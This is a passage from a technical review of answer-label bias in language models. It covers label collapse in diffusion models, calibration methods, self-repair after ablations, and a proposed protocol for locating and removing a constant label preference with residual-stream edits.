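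### Label collapse in diffusion models

The hardest cases come from Guo and Yuan, who looked for label collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same label whatever the input. They tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Three of them, LLaDA, its chat-tuned version and iLLaDA, are diffusion language models, which start from blank positions and fill them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The other two are Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. The models classified sentences by sentiment or safety after seeing solved examples, using one of 20 word pairs as labels, from "positive" and "negative" to "circle" and "square". With "circle" and "square" as labels and eight examples in the prompt, all five models answered "circle" every time.

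Guo and Yuan first calibrated the scores from a single pass through each model. Of 86 combinations of model and word pair, 45 had collapsed. The table shows how many of the 45 each method brought back to between 20% and 80% for either label.

| Method | Collapsed cases rebalanced |
|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | 16 of 45 |
| Domain-context calibration | 16 of 45 |
| Subtracting the same question's gap without examples | 4 of 45 |
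| Batch calibration | 45 of 45 |

Batch calibration balanced the answers in all 45 cases, which Guo and Yuan call the formal signature of a bias that doesn't depend on the question. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Unless the gaps are badly skewed, about half of them lie above their average, so subtracting the average will balance the answers even if the gaps are pure noise. Accuracy is a better test, because subtracting the average from noise can't restore it. Calibration restored accuracy in 36 of the 45 cases, so in those the model did distinguish the sentences, but an offset hid it. In the other nine, the answers were balanced but didn't reflect any ability to distinguish the sentences.

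The methods differed more in a further test with four labels. Batch calibration repaired 824 of 894 collapsed cases, while contextual calibration repaired only 49.

#### Correcting the scores during decoding

Diffusion models answer over several rounds rather than in a single pass. LLaDA and its relatives filled three positions over eight rounds, keeping the tokens with the highest confidence scores after each round and blanking the rest. Guo and Yuan applied the contextual calibration correction to the two label scores in every round, which repaired 4 of 96 conditions. In two of them, "positive" fell from 89% to 51% of LLaDA's answers and from 90% to 50% in the chat-tuned version. The other two repairs, both in iLLaDA, barely count. "Easy" fell from 96% to 77% of answers, and "safe" rose from 0% to about 26% at best, then fell to 5% as more examples were added to the prompt.

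The figure of 4 in 96 understates the success rate, because many of the 96 conditions had never collapsed. Three of the repairs came from the prompts with eight examples, where 26 cases from these models had collapsed on the single-pass scores, which puts the rate nearer one in nine. The correction was also poor, since contextual calibration had rescued only 6 of the same 26 cases on single-pass scores. Much of the failure may therefore come from the estimate rather than the decoding. Guo and Yuan did not insert the batch average, which had worked much better.

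Decoding adds problems of its own. With "true" and "false" as labels, the chat-tuned LLaDA's single-pass scores separated the sentences with 65% to 94% accuracy, yet its final answers were "true" up to 99% of the time. Something in the repeated rounds created a preference that was absent from the first pass, so a correction estimated from a single pass can't account for it. The inserted correction also shifted one fairly balanced case from 59.5% "safe" to 22.5%, and with "light" and "dark" as labels it raised the share of answers that were neither word from 1% to 23%.

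#### What sets the repairable cases apart

Whether contextual calibration removes the bias from single-pass scores depends on how much of the preference is already present when the input has no content. Guo and Yuan measure this with the prior share, which is the size of the gap on inputs like "N/A" divided by the size of the average gap on real sentences. They calculated it for the 38 cases in which a model gave one label at least 95% of the time. Contextual calibration repaired none of the 18 cases with a share below 0.55, but it repaired four of the five with a share of 0.8 or more. Results were mixed between those values.

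The boundary follows largely from arithmetic. Suppose the gaps on real sentences average +5 with a standard deviation of 2, and "N/A" gives a gap of +2, which is a 0.4 share of that average. Subtracting 2 leaves an average of +3, and about 93% of the answers stay the same. Lowering that to 80% would require subtracting about 3.3, a share of 0.66. If the gaps were more spread out, a smaller share would lower it to 80%, so no single cut-off can hold for every model.

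The share depends on both the model and the word pair. For "circle" and "square" it was 0.95 in Llama-3, and calibration reduced "circle" from 100% of answers to 49%. In iLLaDA it was 0.61 for the same pair, and calibration changed nothing. The share can also change with the prompt. Calibration kept LLaDA's "positive" and "negative" answers nearly balanced with up to 16 examples, but by 24 the model was again answering "positive" every time. Part of the preference evidently appears only when a real sentence follows the examples, so measuring with "N/A" misses it.

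### Success at the output and the source of the bias

Subtracting a constant from the label gap adds no evidence about the right answer. When it raises accuracy, as it did by 28.9 points on the short stories, that evidence must already have been in the gap. The improvement therefore shows that the preference could be separated from the content at the output.

Successful calibration does not show where the preference arose. Calibration adjusts the final gap between the labels, where an extra 0.8 for D is the same whether layer 5 or layer 30 added it. Guo and Yuan, for example, applied the logit lens to Llama-3, iLLaDA and LLaDA, each with 32 layers. In Llama-3 and iLLaDA, the gap stayed near zero through the middle layers and emerged only in the last few. In LLaDA, four of the ten word pairs they examined, including "circle" and "square", had a large gap before the first layer ran. Yet batch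 calibration rebalanced every collapsed case in all three models.

The early gap in LLaDA might not be the one that reaches the output. Before the first layer, the answer position holds only the code for a blank, which is the same for every sentence, so the lens reading there is a fixed number for each pair of words. Later layers could cancel this gap and write a new preference in the same direction. Testing whether the early gap persists or is replaced requires changing the state inside the network, because calibration would subtract the same gap in either case.

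## How to test whether the bias can be removed

Anyone with an open-weight model can tell most of these explanations apart, because they can edit the model's internal state as well as its output scores. The experiment needs a model of about 8 billion parameters, 1,000 four-option questions with known answers, and software that can read and change the residual stream. A constant bias may enter in an early or late layer, so one set of tests locates where the bias enters and another checks whether it varies between questions.

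### Setting up the questions

The test presents each question in four orders that balance text, letter and line, as in the planet question, then repeats the whole set with P, Q, R and S as labels. The model should answer with a single label and no written reasoning. Two checks come before any measurement. The first confirms that the four labels together hold most of the probability, and the second compares the top label with the written answer on a sample of full replies.

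Moving the option letters and positions separately matters because a test that moves both at once can make a model look more consistent than it is. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) measured how consistently models answered after training meant to reduce the bias. On JudgeBench, where models act as graders, consistency was 79.0% when only the letters changed and 45.5% when only the positions changed. On PreferenceBench, it was 87.2% when letters and positions moved together, but 62.8% and 66.9% when they moved separately.

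### How many questions are enough

The standard error of a label's share q over n questions is

SE = √( q(1 − q) / n )

The standard error of a 25% share is about 4.3 percentage points with 100 questions and 1.4 with 1,000. If a model picks D on 33 of 100 questions, the excess is less than two standard errors. A model choosing at random among four labels would give at least one of them a share that large about one time in six, so the result is weak evidence of bias. With 1,000 questions, a 33% share is almost six standard errors above 25%, which is very unlikely to be chance.

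Results from four orders of the same question aren't independent, so the analysis should average them first and treat each question as one data point. The label gap usually needs fewer questions than the label share, because it measures how far D leads and not only whether it wins. If D's average lead over B varies between questions with a standard deviation of 2, 500 questions give a standard error of 0.09, which is small enough to detect an offset of 0.8 and to tell whether an edit halves it.

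A suitable test for comparing accuracy before and after an edit is McNemar's exact test, which counts only the questions that changed between right and wrong. If an edit makes 12 right answers wrong and corrects 4 wrong ones, the p-value is about 0.08, even if the model answered 1,000 questions.

### Measuring the offset and following it through the layers

For each question, averaging the output gap between D and B over the four orders isolates the effect of the letter itself. Averaging the scores by text instead shows how far the model's highest-scoring text leads the next one, which measures the strength of the model's evidence. Both numbers come from the same four runs.

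One test is to split the questions into two random halves, average each letter's pull on the first half, and subtract those averages from the label scores on the second. The second half is then sorted by strength of evidence. If the bias is a constant offset, the pull should be about the same everywhere, for example 0.8 on both the clearest and the least clear questions. If it is a fallback under uncertainty, the pull should grow as the evidence weakens, for example from about 0.1 on the clearest questions to 1.6 on the least clear. Normalisation can produce a similar pattern because it divides the same push by a different number on each question. Multiplying each gap by the size of the final stream before comparing removes this effect.

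The test uses the logit lens to measure the average gap between D and B after every layer. It then subtracts any constant that the normalisation or the output bias adds, and divides by the size of the final stream instead of the current one so that readings from different layers are comparable.

### Removing the preference at one layer

The usual way to remove a direction is to delete everything the state contains along it:

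h ← h − (h · v̂) v̂

Here v̂ is the direction, scaled to length 1. This is too blunt for answer bias. In late layers the direction that separates D from B also carries the model's reasons for choosing D or B on this question, so deleting it would lower accuracy even in an unbiased model. Subtracting only the average preference leaves the differences between questions in place:

h ← h − ḡ_ℓ s_ℓ u / ‖u‖²

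where ḡ_ℓ is the average lens gap at layer ℓ on the first half of the questions, s_ℓ is the size of the stream there, and u is the direction that separates D from B. Apply the shift at the last position, let the remaining layers run, and measure the output gap on the second half. Repeat this for each layer in turn, with one edit per run.

If the later layers don't respond, the output gap falls by ḡ_ℓ s_ℓ / s_L. The share that they rebuild is

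rebuilt = 1 − (actual fall) / (expected fall)

If the expected fall is 0.8 but the output gap falls by only 0.24, later layers have restored 70% of the preference that the edit removed. They may have responded to the edit, or attention heads may have copied the preference again from the option lines, where the edit was never applied. Applying a matching edit at the ends of the options helps to distinguish these two explanations. Removing the average preference at every later layer as well provides another comparison. If that works where the single edit failed, later layers had been writing the preference back along the same direction.

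The direction u comes from the unembedding, and a middle layer may represent the choice differently. It is therefore worth fitting a second direction from the states themselves, by subtracting the average state on questions where the evidence favours B from the average where it favours D. One simple way to check whether such a direction is stable is to fit it separately on two halves of the data and compare the results. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.82 between the two versions of its own direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

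### Controls and a second task

The test compares the label edit with shifts of the same length in random directions. One random direction isn't enough, since Alam's ten random sets of attention heads gave very different results. If the label edit were no different from a random shift, the probability of it having a larger effect than all of 19 random shifts would be 1 in 20.

Random directions are a weak test of the label gap. In a stream with 4,096 entries, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with u, so it hardly changes the gap between D and B. Random shifts are more useful for measuring how much general damage an edit of that size does. A stricter test is to reverse the edit, which should raise D's lead by as much as the original lowered it.

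The next step is to apply the same edit, unchanged, to a different set of questions with the letters A to D, and to check whether the model has any preference to remove when the labels are P to S. The last step is to measure accuracy on unrelated tasks such as arithmetic and summarising, counting replies with no usable answer as failures. The GPT-2 edits and Bias Node Pruning both made summaries worse.

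The table lists the results that would favour each explanation.

| Step | Result | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Permute options, change labels | The preference stays on the last line under every label | Carried forward, if the model picks a line before it finds the letter |
| | The preference follows the letter D to every line | Written late, when the model turns its choice into a letter |
| | The labels hold little probability, or written answers show no preference | Misleading reading |
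| Record the gap at every layer | The average gap reaches its final size by the middle layers and stays there | Carried forward |
| | The average gap is near zero until the last third | Written late |
| | A clear gap in the middle layers is absent at the output | Misleading reading, or a correction by later layers |
| Subtract an offset fitted on the other half | The pull is equal on clear and unclear questions, and accuracy rises | Constant offset |
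| | The pull grows as the evidence weakens | Fallback under uncertainty |
| Remove the preference at one layer | An edit in the middle layers brings the output gap to zero | Carried forward |
| | Only edits in the last few layers do so | Written late |
| | The output gap passes zero and favours B | Misleading reading, because later layers were already cancelling the gap |
| | The gap comes back | Self-repair, or a copy from other positions |
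| Repeat on another task | The same correction works | Constant offset |
| | It is too strong on easy questions and too weak on hard ones | Fallback under uncertainty |
| Random directions, unrelated tasks | Random shifts do as much, or other abilities suffer equally | None, because the edit is only a disturbance |

The first two rows are the least secure, since they rest on studies of how small models bind an option to its letter.

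### Self-repair

When researchers remove one component of a network (an ablation), later components often make up for part of the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, using 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. In each run they replaced one layer's output with its output from a different prompt. They then compared the layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the top token's logit, with its total effect, which is how far that logit falls once the later layers have run on the altered state.

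For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, since later layers also lose the removed layer's output. When an attention layer in the middle of the network was removed, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from a later attention layer whose contribution grew. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's logit and lowered it less after its lead had shrunk.

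Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the result to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it costs only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed.

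Some of this repair is a side effect of normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so dividing by its size enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They suggest either not replacing outputs with zeros, which changes the stream's size most, or holding the normalisation fixed.

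This problem affects the label gap less than a single logit. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing the head makes the stream 5% smaller. The logit becomes 14.5 / 0.95, or about 15.3, which is higher than before. If the same head contributes 0.5 to a label gap of 0.8, removing it changes the gap to 0.3 / 0.95, or about 0.32. The gap drops by about 0.48, which is close to the head's full contribution.

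#### Backups and counterweights

When a component is removed, others can compensate and hide its importance almost completely. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined a well-known task in which GPT-2 Small must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Three attention heads supply the name, but removing them reduced its lead over the other name, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

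Gong and colleagues find backup heads by removing each remaining head twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and looking for heads whose removal has a larger effect the second time. This method separated the known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they replaced the main heads with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the larger effect was specific to removing the main heads. Someone who deletes a neuron that favours D and sees little change could search for its backups in the same way.

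A backup that switches on after damage isn't the only possibility. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many apparent repairs come from counterweights, components that already oppose a signal in the intact model and oppose it less when it weakens. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the ability to separate the two answers. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in those neurons from its normal value to its value on the opposite statement, and measured the contribution of each later component r:

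E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here λ is the strength of the signal. It is 1 at the signal's normal value, 0 when there is no difference between true and false, and −1 at the opposite statement's value. A negative γ_r marks a counterweight. Of 81 components the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well.

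Removing a label preference in steps of, say, 25% can help distinguish a counterweight from a backup. A counterweight would produce a steady response, while a backup that switches on would produce a bend in the response. Both can occur together. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), removing ten heads one at a time from Pythia-410M increased the backups' contribution and gradually reduced other heads' suppression of the answer.

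Ahmad and colleagues' result doesn't establish that counterweights oppose answer bias. They varied only how much the neurons' values differ between true and false statements and left the average value unchanged. A constant preference for "True" would be part of that average.

#### What this means for edits and ablations

Neighbouring layers also counteract each other in normal operation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one added. The effect is strongest in the first two thirds of the network. When they doubled what one layer added, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they deleted it, the next layer sometimes added part of it back. A gap that appears at one middle layer may therefore be gone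 at the next, and the next layer may reverse more of an edit made there than of one made in the last third. They measured whole vectors on ordinary text, so the direction between two labels could behave differently.

Self-repair makes a failed ablation hard to interpret. The weak effects of swapping attention in GPT-2's heads could partly reflect compensation by later layers. A successful ablation is safer evidence. The neurons that Shao and colleagues removed must have contributed to the preference for the digit 1 at least as much as the change in output showed, unless the removal also disrupted something else. Self-repair can't explain why Bias Node Pruning left Mistral's preference unchanged, because that method changes the unembedding and no later layer exists to compensate.

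### Whether an edit works elsewhere

The closest test of removing an answer-position direction used reward models, which score answers and help train other models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) deleted the directions that represent whether the selected answer is at A, B, C or D. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions, in percentage points, before and after the deletion. A model without the bias would have a standard deviation close to 0.

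| Test | DeBERTa | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-MC (maths) | 27.7 → 4.3 | 17.2 → 16.0 | 7.8 → 6.4 | 10.8 → 7.9 | 7.6 → 7.7 |
| MMLU | 15.0 → 7.7 | 1.4 → 1.5 | 2.0 → 2.0 | 5.3 → 4.2 | 0.8 → 0.9 |
| PlausibleQA | 26.7 → 2.7 | 14.3 → 13.5 | 9.2 → 6.8 | 10.8 → 8.0 | 5.9 → 5.9 |
| BigBench | 19.8 → 10.9 | 6.1 → 6.9 | 2.4 → 2.2 | 6.1 → 7.5 | 3.8 → 3.8 |

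The reduction was statistically significant in 9 of the 20 cases. It was large only in DeBERTa, which also started with the largest bias. But Skywork-Qwen-0.6B started with a spread of 17.2 points on the maths questions and kept nearly all of it, so a large bias doesn't guarantee this edit will work.

#### Pruning fitted to one context

In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) tested how far an edit carries over to new situations. They studied racial bias rather than a preference for an answer label. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct how much to offer for a product, and changed only the seller's name. Over ten products, the prices it suggested were on average 0.59 standard deviations lower when the name was typical of Black Americans.

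Ma and colleagues then switched off neurons that were highly active for the Black-associated names but not for the white-associated ones. They chose the neurons using the same product, the other nine products, or different situations such as hiring a service or making a financial decision. They repeated the procedure with attention heads.

| Source of the pruned components | Neurons | Attention heads |
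|---|---|---|
| No pruning | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| Same product | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Other products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Other situations | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Pruning neurons chosen for one product nearly removed the difference for that product, while pruning neurons chosen from other situations removed a little over a third of it. Ma and colleagues conclude that the bias is partly general and partly specific to the context. The comparison probably exaggerates how specific it is, because in the two broader versions they pruned only the neurons that every product or situation had in common, and therefore pruned fewer neurons. Pruning the same number each time would show how much of the decline in effectiveness comes from the change of context.

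At least 98% of the pruned models' answers stayed within the original range of prices. This shows that the models could still do this task, but it is little evidence of how well they would do unrelated ones. An edit for answer bias needs both checks in the protocol: one on a second task with the same labels and one on a set of tasks without labels.

#### Steering is easier towards some labels

A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to the residual stream to make a behaviour more or less likely, so the edit in the protocol is a kind of steering. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering on 40 datasets with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Each question had two options, one of which showed the target behaviour. They built each vector from the average difference between the model's states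 at the two answers, and balanced the data so that the target answer was A as often as B and, where it applied, "Yes" as often as "No".

They then added the vector at several strengths and measured how steeply the label gap changed with strength, a slope they call steerability. The vectors worked better for some labels than others, even though the data was balanced. Steering towards "Yes" was generally easier than towards "No", while the easier letter depended on the dataset. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions.

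If the gap at strength λ is g₀ + kλ, ordinary answer bias, such as a preference for D, raises g₀, the gap's value at λ = 0, whereas this steerability bias changes the slope k. Calibration can correct g₀ but has no effect on k.

A debiasing edit could have the same fault. For example, it might lower D's lead over B by 1.4 when D is correct and by 0.2 when B is correct. The average reduction would be 0.8, as intended, but most of it would come from pushing the model away from correct answers. Reporting the effect separately for each correct label would reveal this, and the balanced orders already provide the data.

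Tan, Chanin and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering tended to keep working on datasets where it had worked well before, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, although its effect was weaker on average. Vectors carried over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. For answer bias, this suggests first measuring the unedited model's label gap on the new task, because the old edit may not work if the gap is very different.
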